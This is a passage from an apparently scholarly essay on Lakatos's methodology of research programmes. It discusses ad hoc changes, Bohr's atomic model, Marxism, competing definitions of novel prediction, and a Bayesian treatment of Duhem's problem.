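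The third fault is that a change does not follow from the programme's positive heuristic. This fault is harder to recognise, because the change predicts new facts and some of the predictions succeed. Lakatos's example is the formula for the radiation of a hot body that Max Planck published in 1900, after adjusting an older formula to fit new measurements. It was correct, but at first no physical idea explained why. Planck soon found a derivation that used discrete amounts of energy, and this became the starting point of quantum theory. Lakatos called all three senses of ad hoc "unfailingly pejorative", but Planck's formula was one of the most fruitful guesses in physics. The term seems to describe fairly what the formula lacked in 1900, but it seems misleading as a judgement of the formula's worth.

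Lakatos's stronger reason for the third category came from social psychology. He cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had pointed out that better experiments make a theory harder to confirm in physics but easier to confirm in psychology. A physicist usually predicts a number, and a more precise measurement is more likely to reveal an error in it. A psychologist often predicts only that two groups will differ, and a large enough sample will show a difference between almost any two groups. A series of unconnected guesses can therefore yield confirmed predictions. Lakatos suspected that much of the work Meehl criticised was of this kind, and he required a plan so that such work would not count as progress.

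### The tacking paradox

Lakatos also uses this requirement to answer the tacking paradox, in which a theory gains content by taking on an unrelated claim. Let T₁ be Newton's theory, and let S be the guess that a certain lake contains an unknown species of fish. The theory "T₁ and S" satisfies C2 and C3, and if a biologist catches one of the fish, it also satisfies C4. The same would be true of astrology with S added to it.

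Only C1 excludes the fish. A plan to treat planets as gravitating bodies suggests looking for Neptune, but not for fish.

We cannot replace the plan with the logical rule that a new prediction counts only if it follows from the old theory and the addition together, and from neither alone. The prediction of Neptune satisfies this rule, because astronomers needed both Newton's laws and the hypothesis of another planet to derive the irregularities of Uranus and the place to point the telescope. The prediction about the fish does not, because it follows from S alone. But an opponent can replace S with the statement "if Newton's theory is true, the lake contains the fish". The prediction then follows from this statement and Newton's theory together, and from neither alone, so it counts under the rule.

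Lakatos seems to have seen that logic would not be enough. He called his requirement a sort of simplicity condition and admitted it was a concession to Duhem, who had left such matters to good sense. His version is more definite than Duhem's when scientists have stated their plan beforehand, as the sequence of Newton's models suggests Newton could have done. It is much less definite when the plan itself changes, and Lakatos allowed for such "creative shifts" in the positive heuristic. His examples include some of the best steps in the programmes he admired. But if a physicist may revise the plan to make room for a good idea, it is not obvious what stops an astrologer from revising a plan to make room for an arbitrary one.

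A sensible reply to the paradox is that a good addition changes what the rest of the theory predicts in many cases, whereas the claim about fish changes no prediction about the planets. But this is a matter of degree, so the reply works well against absurd examples, which nobody was tempted to accept, and helps less with the patched theories that Lakatos wanted to criticise.

### Bohr's atom

Bohr's theory of the atom passed from rapid progress to degeneration in about twelve years, and the changes are well enough documented to test the definitions. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a small planetary system, with electrons orbiting a heavy, positively charged nucleus. According to James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz's accepted theory of electromagnetism, an orbiting electron should radiate energy and fall into the nucleus, but atoms don't collapse in this way.

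In 1913 Bohr postulated that an electron in certain permitted orbits, called "stationary states", does not radiate. It emits light only when it drops from one stationary state to another, and the light's frequency ν is given by E = hν, where E is the energy released and h is Planck's constant. Ordinary mechanics governs the electron within a stationary state but not during the jump. Lakatos counted five such postulates as the hard core. They contradicted the Maxwell–Lorentz theory, which physicists continued to use for almost everything else.

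Popper held that a theory containing a contradiction is useless, because any statement follows from a contradiction and the theory rules out nothing. Lakatos thought this too severe. He agreed that science must aim at consistency if it aims at truth, but thought physicists could isolate an inconsistency for a time and carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was tacitly relying on a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. In practice, Bohr's postulates specified where the old theory applied, and physicists could derive definite predictions without ever using the old theory and the postulates together.

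The predictions concerned spectra, the patterns of bright lines at particular wavelengths that a glowing gas emits. For an atom with a single electron and a nucleus of charge Z, Bohr's theory gives the wavelength λ of each line as

1/λ = Z²R(1/a² − 1/b²),

where a and b are whole numbers that label the lower and upper orbits, and R is a constant that Bohr could calculate from the charge and mass of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light. For hydrogen Z is 1. An electron that falls from the third orbit to the second should emit light with 1/λ = 5R/36, which gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. This is the well-known red line of hydrogen.

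Spectroscopists already knew the series of lines with a = 2, which Johann Balmer had described in 1885, and the series with a = 3. Lakatos's first model of the programme, M₁, also predicted series with a = 1, 4 and 5, and he credits Theodore Lyman, Frederick Brackett and August Pfund with finding them in 1914, 1922 and 1924. Explaining the old lines would have been an achievement by itself, but the three new series are the clearest excess content. Bohr had set out to explain why atoms are stable, and Lakatos says Bohr had not heard of Balmer's formula when he wrote the first version of his paper.

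One apparent exception was a peculiar series of lines in the star ζ Puppis, which Edward Pickering, the director of the Harvard College Observatory, reported in 1896. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024) shows from the observatory's records that the discoverer was Williamina Fleming, whom Pickering himself had credited. The lines fitted Balmer's formula if b could take the values 2½, 3½ and so on, and astronomers attributed them to hydrogen. In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced some of them in a tube of hydrogen and helium. M₁ has no orbits with half-numbers, so if these were hydrogen lines, M₁ was wrong.

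Bohr assigned them to helium that had lost one of its two electrons. This is M₂, in which Z is 2. With a = 4 the formula becomes

1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/b²) = R(1/2² − 1/(b/2)²),

and the odd values of b produce the puzzling half-numbers. In the letter *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913) Bohr also noted that some of Fowler's lines had no place in the theory that Fowler had used to interpret them. Bohr's proposal was easy to test, since the lines should appear in a tube with helium and no hydrogen. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) reports that Evans, a colleague in Manchester, soon found them in pure helium.

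According to *The isotope effect* (2011), Fowler reluctantly accepted the assignment and then raised a better objection. If M₂ is right, the constant in front of the bracket should be exactly four times as large for ionised helium as for hydrogen, but Fowler measured a ratio of 4.0016. The discrepancy is only four parts in ten thousand, but spectroscopists could measure wavelengths far more accurately than that.

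Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the electron and the nucleus both move round their common centre of gravity. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m with the "reduced mass" m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Hydrogen's nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and helium's about 7,300 times. The ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7300) ≈ 4.0016.

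McEachern and Friedrich report that Bohr's contemporaries had regarded his model as ad hoc because he had tailored it to hydrogen, and that its agreement with the helium measurements, to five digits, made it much more credible. When Einstein heard of the helium result, he called the theory one of the greatest discoveries.

By Lakatos's conditions, the correction that gives M₃ was not a patch, even though Bohr made it after Fowler had pointed out the discrepancy. It followed from the plan of treating the atom as a planetary system, and Newton had made the same change when he let the Sun move. Lakatos went further and claimed that Bohr's programme would have reached M₃ without any prompting from experiment. This is plausible but impossible to check, and he warned that parts of his sketch should be taken with "tons" of salt.

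M₃ also had new content. If the constant depends on the mass of the nucleus, two isotopes of the same element should have slightly different spectra. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (Kragh, 2013) recounts that Bohr realised this late in 1913 and even looked for a heavy form of hydrogen this way with a colleague in Copenhagen. In 1932 Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde used the effect to discover deuterium, which has about twice the mass of ordinary hydrogen. The extra mass shifts the red line by less than a fifth of a nanometre. Bohr had also calculated that an electron in the 33rd orbit would make an atom about a thousand times as wide as usual, and that such atoms could survive only in very thin gas. Radio astronomers detected even larger ones in interstellar space in 1965. Physicists had replaced Bohr's programme by both dates, so a 1925 count of its confirmed predictions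 would have been too low.

Arnold Sommerfeld made the next extension in 1915, when he replaced the circular orbits with ellipses. This change by itself gave no new energies and therefore no new lines. But according to Einstein's theory of relativity, a very fast electron gains mass, and when Sommerfeld included this effect, each line split into several lying close together. Albert Michelson had seen hydrogen lines split into close pairs in 1891. On Lakatos's account, these pairs had not troubled Bohr, who trusted that a later model would explain them.

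Atoms with more than one electron were harder to explain. In 1913 Bohr pictured them as flat systems of electrons circling in rings. Kragh writes that physicists had realised by 1920 at the latest that this picture was inadequate. Bohr and Kramers could not get satisfactory results even for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. Bohr then developed a more elaborate theory of interlocking elliptical orbits to explain the periodic table. Many physicists abroad assumed that he had detailed calculations he had not published. Kramers later recalled that there were none, and that Bohr had combined spectroscopic and chemical results by intuition. The theory was widely praised for a few years, but it was hard to assess by its predictions because Bohr could not calculate its consequences.

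Lakatos placed the programme's decline in the mid-1920s. One sign came from the spectra of two-atom molecules. In Bohr's theory the energy of a rotating molecule is proportional to m², where m is a whole number, so the steps between neighbouring energies are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. The measurements disagreed, and physicists replaced m² with m(m + 1), which makes the steps 2 : 4 : 6. This fitted, but nothing in the programme explained it. Another sign was a set of unexplained double lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium, which Alfred Landé accounted for in 1924 with a special rule. In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed that the electron spins, although on their picture its surface would have to move faster than light. Ralph Kronig had already had the same idea but had left it unpublished for that reason.

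Meanwhile, Louis de Broglie suggested in 1924 that electrons behave like waves. The wave mechanics that grew from this explained Bohr's rule for the permitted orbits and the troublesome m(m + 1). It also predicted that electrons reflected from a crystal would form a diffraction pattern, which Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer then observed. Wave mechanics superseded Bohr's programme in Lakatos's sense because it kept what Bohr's theory had got right, added new content, and had some of that content confirmed.

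The beginning and end of this history fit the definitions well, but the decline was less tidy than Lakatos suggests. He says the programme was already degenerating when de Broglie's paper appeared. Yet he counts among its successes the exclusion principle, which Wolfgang Pauli published in 1925. This rule, that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, explained why certain lines were missing and anticipated unknown facts. Lakatos lists spin as a symptom of decline, but it is part of physics today. Physicists gave up the picture of a little rotating ball and kept the quantity, and Lakatos himself observed that the conflict with relativity disappears if "spin" is not taken literally. A physicist in 1925 would have found it hard to tell which of the new hypotheses were patches.

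### The charge against Marxism

Lakatos's chief example of a degenerating programme outside physics is Marxism. He had been a committed Communist in Hungary and spent years in a prison camp under the regime he had helped to establish. Popper had complained that Marxists made their theory untestable, whereas Lakatos objected that it had never successfully predicted a surprising fact. Marxism had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and that there would be no revolutions in socialist societies and no conflicts of interest between them. Lakatos granted that these predictions were bold, but all of them failed.

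Marxists then explained the failures. They attributed rising living standards in the industrial countries to imperialism, and they also explained why the revolution had come first to backward Russia, why there were uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and why the Soviet Union and China had quarrelled. Lakatos objected that they had devised each explanation after the event and had not used it to predict anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a decline in two stages, in which Marxism first had new content that failed and later had no new content. Lakatos allowed that Marxism was unified and had a broad plan for dealing with anomalies, and in that respect it was better off than the social psychology he disliked.

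A defender of Marxism could argue that the later explanations did predict something. Lenin's theory of imperialism, for instance, implied that the capitalist powers would go to war again over markets and territory, and within a generation they did. But many non-Marxists also feared another war after 1918, so the war was hardly unexpected, and predicting a war without a date or a list of belligerents is much weaker than predicting a wavelength. Lakatos's challenge to name a new fact that Marxism had predicted since 1917 is fair, but answering it would require a historian's search, and he offered only a list of failures.

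A more damaging question is which programme Lakatos was judging. Claims about harmony between socialist states belong to the official doctrine of the Soviet Union and its allies. A Marxist historian's work on how changes in agriculture affected medieval law doesn't obviously depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science, though perhaps not every form of Marxism. To extend the verdict to the other forms, he would have had to show that they share the same hard core and record, which he didn't attempt.

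A defender also gains little by pointing out that Lakatos named no better theory of capitalism and that, on his own account, falsification needs one. A programme can be degenerating without a rival, because the definition compares each version with the one before. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that Lakatos thought people must hold on to such a programme until something better appears, and his remarks on Marxism suggest that he didn't.

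The best reason for caution is that such verdicts can be overturned. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme, and that the hereditarian programme was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen from one generation to the next far too fast for heredity to be the cause. The environmental programme was now the better supported of the two. Marxism might in principle recover in the same way, but so might every failed programme, and the possibility is not evidence for any of them.

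### Judging a whole series

Popper said both that Marxism was irrefutable and that it had been refuted. Lakatos thought this confusion came from using one word for both the hard core and the core together with a particular protective belt. Once the two are separated, the verdict on the series of theories may be the opposite of what the verdicts on its members would suggest.

Nearly every model in Bohr's programme failed. The measured ratio of 4.0016 refuted M₂, the double lines of hydrogen counted against M₃, and Sommerfeld's model predicted lines that never appeared. But each replacement explained its predecessor's failure and made new predictions, and over the same years physicists learned a great deal about atoms. Someone who judged each model only by whether it passed its tests would see only the failures.

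A series of theories can degenerate even if each one is scientific by Popper's criterion. Suppose a prophet announces that the world will end on 1 May and, when it does not, finds an error in the calculation and announces 1 June. Each forecast is testable, and the prophet admits each failure, but the series produces only false predictions. A series can also degenerate without any failed predictions, if all its predictions are of facts already known.

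The order of events also matters. Lakatos imagined four successive hypotheses, H₁ to H₄. The first three each get some new predictions right and others wrong, while H₄ survives all its tests. If a scientist publishes them one at a time and experimenters test each one, the result looks like Popper's picture of conjecture and refutation. If the scientist works alone and publishes only H₄, the same evidence looks like an unbroken success. But if experimenters had collected all the evidence before anyone thought of H₁, Lakatos held that the series would show no empirical progress, even though H₄ agreed with every observation, and that the scientist would have to go on to predict something else. This judgement is harsh, and it depends on taking "new" to mean unknown at the time, a requirement that Lakatos later softened.

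## What counts as a novel prediction

A programme is progressive in Lakatos's sense only if it predicts new facts, so his verdicts depend on what "new" means. Physicists usually list general relativity's explanation of Mercury's motion among the best early evidence for the theory. But astronomers had known about the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century for decades, so if a fact is new only when nobody has yet observed it, the explanation gave the theory no support.

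In *On Novel Facts* (1988), Martin Carrier points out that Lakatos weakened his original requirement by also counting old facts as novel if a programme explains them in a new way. This seems too generous, because a theorist with enough auxiliary hypotheses can find a new explanation for almost anything. Later writers have tried to define which old facts should count.

### Halley, the eclipse and Mercury

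The table applies four definitions to Lakatos's two favourite examples and to Mercury.

| A fact is new if | Return of Halley's comet | Bending of starlight, 1919 | Mercury's orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody knew it when the theorist derived it (temporal novelty) | Yes | Yes | No |
| rival theories rule it out or give no reason to expect it (comparative novelty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the theorist was not trying to explain it (design novelty) | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
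| the theorist did not need it to build the theory or set its adjustable quantities (use novelty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Newton published his theory, according to Lakatos, the popular view was that comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler's little-known theory had them moving in straight lines. Neither view gave any reason to expect a particular comet to come back. In Newton's theory, a comet on an elliptical orbit must return. Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, concluded that they were one comet, and expected it again around 1758. Lakatos overstates the precision of this prediction when he says that Halley watched a brief stretch of the comet's path and calculated its return, seventy-two years later, to the minute. Observers saw the comet in December 1758, and Alexis Clairaut's more careful calculation of the date of its closest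 approach to the Sun was wrong by about a month. The return is new on all four definitions. The sightings of 1531 and 1607 lack use novelty because Halley used them to work out the period.

Before the 1919 eclipse, Einstein's theory predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Nobody had measured this bending, so Einstein could not have adjusted the theory to fit it. A Newtonian who assumed that gravity acts on light would have expected about half as much. Only the amount of bending was therefore comparatively novel, and the observers had to measure it accurately enough to distinguish the two values.

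The comet and the eclipse count as novel under every definition, so they don't help in choosing one. Mercury is more useful because, under temporal novelty, its value as evidence depends on when astronomers happened to make the observation. If they had first noticed the 43 arcseconds in 1920, it would have counted as a novel success for Einstein's theory.

Alan Musgrave proposed the comparative definition in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he counted Mercury's motion as new because it was not a straightforward consequence of Newton's theory, the best rival. Whether it counts as new depends on what "straightforward" means, since Newtonians could derive the motion by adding a planet, Vulcan. Under this definition, the support for a theory also depends on which competitors exist. If someone invents a second theory that predicts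 the same fact, the fact stops being new for the first, although neither the first theory nor the observation has changed.

In 1973 Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed design novelty, under which a fact is new if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Lakatos accepted the amendment and wrote that Mercury had played no role in Einstein's original design, so that the explanation was "an unexpected present from Schwarzschild", the physicist who solved Einstein's equations exactly. This account is inaccurate. Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of his theory on it and got only 18 arcseconds. He obtained the right figure himself in November 1915, before Schwarzschild's solution. Mercury's motion was therefore part of Einstein's problem, so by Zahar's wording it should not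 count as novel.

Zahar's own example suggests that he had a different idea in mind. The philosopher Michael Gardner noticed in 1982 that Zahar defined novelty by the problem a theorist was working on, but illustrated it by saying that Einstein had not used Mercury's motion to construct general relativity. A scientist can want to explain a fact without using it to construct the theory, as Einstein did when he wanted to explain the 43 arcseconds but did not put the number into his equations. A fact that was not used in this way is called use-novel. By this criterion Mercury's motion counts as novel for general relativity, which most physicists would accept.

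### Copernicus and Ptolemy

The choice of definition matters more for Copernicus, who published his theory that the Earth moves round the Sun in 1543. Using temporal novelty, Lakatos had to conclude that the Copernican programme had no confirmed new prediction until astronomers saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's. He dated this to 1616, though Galileo saw the phases in 1610. But Kepler and Galileo had both sided with Copernicus before 1600. Vincenzo Crupi, in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), reports that many historians and philosophers think the two men were simply lucky to have chosen the right theory without good evidence. Duhem went further and wrote that logic had been on the side of their opponents.

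Lakatos and Zahar argued in a joint paper that the evidence for Copernicus's theory had been in plain view for centuries. The planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but each one periodically stops, moves backwards for weeks or months, stops again and resumes its course. Astronomers call the stops stations and the backward movements retrogressions. In Ptolemy's theory the Earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. The planet appears to move backwards when its backward motion on the epicycle is faster than the forward motion of the centre. Ptolemy had to choose the sizes and speeds of the circles to match observations. In Copernicus's theory the backward motion is an illusion caused by the Earth's own motion. When the Earth overtakes Mars, Mars seems to move backwards, as a slower car does when seen from a faster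 one.

Copernicus's basic picture also connects facts that were separate in Ptolemy's theory. Let Tₑ be the Earth's year, Tₚ the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, and t the interval between its retrogressions. For a planet outside the Earth's orbit, the Earth gains 1/Tₑ − 1/Tₚ of a circuit per unit of time, and overtakes the planet whenever it has gained a full circuit. Therefore

1/t = 1/Tₑ − 1/Tₚ.

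Copernicus used the measured value of t to calculate Tₚ, so the value for Mars is not a test of the equation. But the equation requires 1/t to be smaller than 1/Tₑ for every outer planet, so t must be longer than a year. Astronomers can recognise an outer planet because it sometimes appears opposite the Sun in the sky. The measured values of t are about 780 days for Mars, 399 for Jupiter and 378 for Saturn. The basic picture in Ptolemy's theory would also have allowed a value of 200 days.

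Lakatos and Zahar supported their case with an imaginary history. Suppose that in 1520 cloudy Polish skies have kept astronomers from noticing retrogression, the apparent backward motion of planets. One astronomer proposes that the planets circle the Sun, and another that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Then reports of retrogression arrive from the Mediterranean, where the skies are clearer. This would be a dramatic success for the first astronomer, while the second would have to add epicycles.

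Neil Thomason objected in 1992, as Crupi recounts, that retrogression was a dominant problem of Western astronomy and that Copernicus certainly meant to explain it. By Zahar's own definition, it was therefore not new. Thomason accepted a few lesser-known facts as new for Copernicus, such as that Mars moves backwards over a longer arc than Jupiter, and Jupiter over a longer arc than Saturn. Nobody had thought these lengths important to the structure of the heavens.

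Crupi tries to rescue the argument with a definition that does not mention what Copernicus was thinking. An observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if there is some other observed fact E such that:

1. F follows from T and E together.
2. F does not follow from T alone.
3. E and F are logically independent.

For example, Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's picture this means that Mars lies outside the Earth's orbit, since an inner planet never appears so far from the Sun. It follows that Mars will move backwards when it is opposite the Sun, which is what astronomers observe. Ptolemy's basic assumptions do not lead from the first observation to the second. A complete Ptolemaic model does imply the second, but only because astronomers have built it in, so condition 2 fails. Crupi finds nine facts that support Copernicus in this way, including the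 retrogressions themselves. (He admits that one could invent artificial theories that satisfy the three conditions, so they need some of the same protection against arbitrary additions as Lakatos's account.)

The argument works well against Ptolemy but less well against Tycho Brahe, who proposed in 1588 that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. In Tycho's system the planets have the same positions relative to the Earth as in Copernicus's, so the retrogressions follow just as directly. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a version of Ptolemy's, and his list of basic geocentric assumptions leaves out the claim that the planets circle the Sun. If that claim belongs to Tycho's hard core, Copernicus's advantage over Tycho seems to disappear. Replying that Tycho took the idea from Copernicus would not restore the advantage, because Crupi's definition excludes biographical facts.

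Kepler, at least, seems to have reasoned much as Crupi suggests. In 1581 the astronomer Christopher Clavius dismissed Copernicus's success, arguing that a clever person can always derive true conclusions from false premises. Kepler replied in 1596 that a Copernican can go further and "infer one phenomenon from another".

Crupi also raises a difficulty for his own side. Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew the relevant facts. If those facts favoured the theory so strongly, it is surprising that it found so little support. Crupi considers the historian Lucio Russo's suggestion that later Greek astronomers did accept it and that their works are lost, but he acknowledges that few historians agree. A simpler answer is that the ancients also had evidence against the theory. Nobody could feel the Earth move, it was at rest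 according to the best available physics, and astronomers saw none of the yearly shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce.

### Biography and free parameters

Thomason's objection applies well beyond astronomy. Suppose two physicists independently write down the same equations, one hoping to explain Mercury's orbit and the other for purely mathematical reasons. If design novelty is right, the orbit supports the theory when the second physicist proposes it but not when the first does. A historian who found an old letter about Einstein's hopes could also weaken the evidence for general relativity without any new observation. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem to affect how well supported the theory is.

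John Worrall, who studied under Lakatos and edited his papers, replies that the theorist's history is only a clue to a logical relation between theory and fact. Theories often contain free parameters, quantities whose values the core of the theory leaves open. A scientist has to use some observations to set them, and those observations cannot also test the core. Whether a fact can test the core therefore depends on whether the scientist needed it to set a parameter, regardless of what the scientist had in mind.

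According to one theory, a spring's stretch s is proportional to the weight w hung on it, so that s = kw, where k is an unknown constant. If a weight of 2 kg stretches the spring by 6 cm, then k = 3 and the theory fits the measurement exactly. But it would have fitted equally well if the stretch had been 7 cm, with k = 3.5. A rival theory, that the stretch is proportional to the square of the weight, also fits the 6 cm measurement if its constant is 1.5. So this measurement gives no reason to prefer either theory. With both constants now fixed, the first theory predicts that a 5 kg weight will stretch the spring by 15 cm, and the second predicts 37.5 cm. If the stretch is 15 cm, the result gives the first theory some support.

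The order of events makes no difference. A scientist who knew both measurements from the start would still need only one of them to find k, and whichever one was left would still be a test.

Mercury gave rise to a real example of the same kind. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken slightly faster than the square of the distance. If the exponent is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians in each revolution. Hall could obtain Mercury's extra motion by setting the exponent to about 2.00000016, but he could have accommodated 30 or 60 arcseconds just as easily. In general relativity the extra turn per revolution is

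6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit) and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Physicists and astronomers had measured all of these for other purposes. For Mercury the result is about 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, and Mercury makes about 415 revolutions in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. If astronomers had measured 30, Einstein could not have changed a constant to match it.

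Worrall does not think that fitting a parameter is improper. He notes that Adams and Le Verrier designed their hypothesis to account for the known irregularities of Uranus. He distinguishes two kinds of support. Facts that a scientist uses to fix a parameter support the specific version of the theory, but only on the assumption that the general theory is already acceptable. A Newtonian could use the irregularities of Uranus to locate the new planet, but they gave no one else a reason to accept Newton's theory. Facts that the scientist did not need for this purpose can support the general theory as well, as the sighting of Neptune did. Worrall's usual example is the wave theory of light. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of bright and dark bands it produces after passing through two slits. If the physicist then uses that wavelength to predict the result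 of a different experiment correctly, the result supports the idea that light is a wave.

This distinction suits research programmes well because it corresponds to the division between the hard core and the protective belt. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Worrall's complaint that if having the right consequences were all that mattered, evidence could never favour one core idea over another, because one can build any core idea into a system with those consequences.

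But counting parameters does not entirely remove the need to know how a scientist arrived at a theory. In 1959 Leslie Kish described a study in which researchers compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. They found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. The claim that one experience goes with one trait has no free parameter, and only someone who knows how many other claims the researchers tried can see its weakness. Worrall could treat the choice among claims as a hidden parameter, which seems right, but he would then have to ask what the researchers did.

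### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call building a theory to fit known facts accommodation, and many have doubted that prediction supports a theory any better. In the nineteenth century William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising fact by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a theory proposed before the data usually has other reasons in its favour, and that these explain its apparent advantage.

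At the opposite extreme, Popper and Lakatos held that a theory gains no support from facts it was built to fit. An example from Colin Howson shows that this is too strong. Someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30 per cent are black. These draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of all the tickets in the urn are black, even though the hypothesis was built from them. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) reports that since the late 1980s most defenders of prediction have accepted that accommodated facts provide some support, and have argued only that predicted facts provide more.

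Patrick Maher argues for the value of prediction with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, writes down the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results alternate between heads and tails. The second person's advantage then almost vanishes, because anyone can see the pattern. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), Worrall argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

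The most convincing current case for prediction concerns overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parameters can match the errors as well as the underlying pattern. It then fits the old data very closely and new data badly. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that successful prediction is evidence that a scientist has avoided this mistake. Crupi compares use novelty with cross-validation, a standard statistical method in which researchers fit a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. The second part is a fair test even if all the data are old. Hitchcock and Sober accept that knowing who predicted what adds nothing if one can inspect the theories directly and compare both their fit and their number of parameters.

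Howson replies that ordinary probability already explains the difference. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 50 per cent. The first predicts a reading of exactly 7, while the second has a free parameter that allows any whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The version of the second theory that gives 7 therefore starts at 5 per cent. If the reading is 7, that version and the first theory both fit perfectly. The first remains ten times as probable as the fitted version, so their probabilities become about 91 and 9 per cent. The fitted version rises from 5 to 9 per cent, while the general theory behind it falls from 50 to 9. Howson takes such cases to show that prediction has no special power of its own. They also show why Lakatos was right to care about prediction, since the theory that allowed fewer possible readings ends up much more probable.

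Finnur Dellsén has recently argued that accommodation can be better than prediction. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a reason to want it, but data collected before the theory existed could not have been faked to support it. This argument concerns how far to trust the data, so it is compatible with the view that a theory gains more support from facts it was not adjusted to fit.

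Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse show how the two considerations can combine. One of the three sets of eclipse results appeared to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Deborah Mayo defends their decision as a proper use of the evidence, while Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate grounds to question it. The same doubt does not apply to the measurements of Mercury's orbit, because astronomers made them in the nineteenth century, before Einstein proposed relativity.

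## Dividing blame between core and auxiliaries

Lakatos treated protecting the hard core as a decision, and judged it by what the programme went on to predict. But a scientist whose prediction has just failed does not yet have those later predictions, and needs some other reason to suspect the auxiliary hypotheses more than the core. Duhem had argued that logic provides no such reason, but since the late 1970s several philosophers have argued that probability theory does, at least when the scientist can say how plausible each assumption was beforehand and what else could have produced the result.

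They rely on Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Bayesians treat a person's confidence in a hypothesis h as a probability between 0 and 1. If P(h) is that probability before some evidence e arrives (the prior) and P(h|e) is the probability afterwards (the posterior), then

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e),

where P(e|h) is how probable the evidence would be if h were true. The rule is often easier to use with odds, the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. To find the new odds, one multiplies the old odds by P(e|h)/P(e|not-h). An unwelcome result therefore damages a theory only so far as the result would have been more probable if the theory were false.

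### The Moon's acceleration

Jon Dorling applied the rule to Duhem's problem in 1979, using an episode from astronomy. Records of ancient eclipses suggested that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace derived an acceleration of the right size from Newton's theory. In 1853 John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls the case an almost perfect controlled experiment, because the same data counted first for the theory and then against it. Scientists had celebrated the agreement as a triumph, but they saw the later mismatch as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that nothing was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation. If tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, the days grow longer and the Moon seems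 to speed up.

Let T be Newton's theory, H the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences are too small to matter, and E the observed acceleration. Dorling gave T a prior of 0.9 and H a prior of 0.6, and treated them as independent. If both are true, E cannot happen. If H is false, an unknown influence is at work, and E is about equally likely whether or not T is true. He put this probability at 1/20, since the influence would need the right size and direction. If H is true and T is false, E can occur only if the correct theory is a rival that produces such an effect by itself. He estimated that such rivals deserved about 1/50 of the confidence an astronomer would give to all alternatives to Newton, including unknown ones.

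The figure of 1/20 cancels out of the calculation. If r is the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to those predicting the effect, then

new odds of T = old odds of T / (1 + r × odds of H).

With r = 1/50 and odds of 1.5 for H, the odds of T fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.74. The probability of T falls from 0.9 to about 0.897, and the probability of H falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

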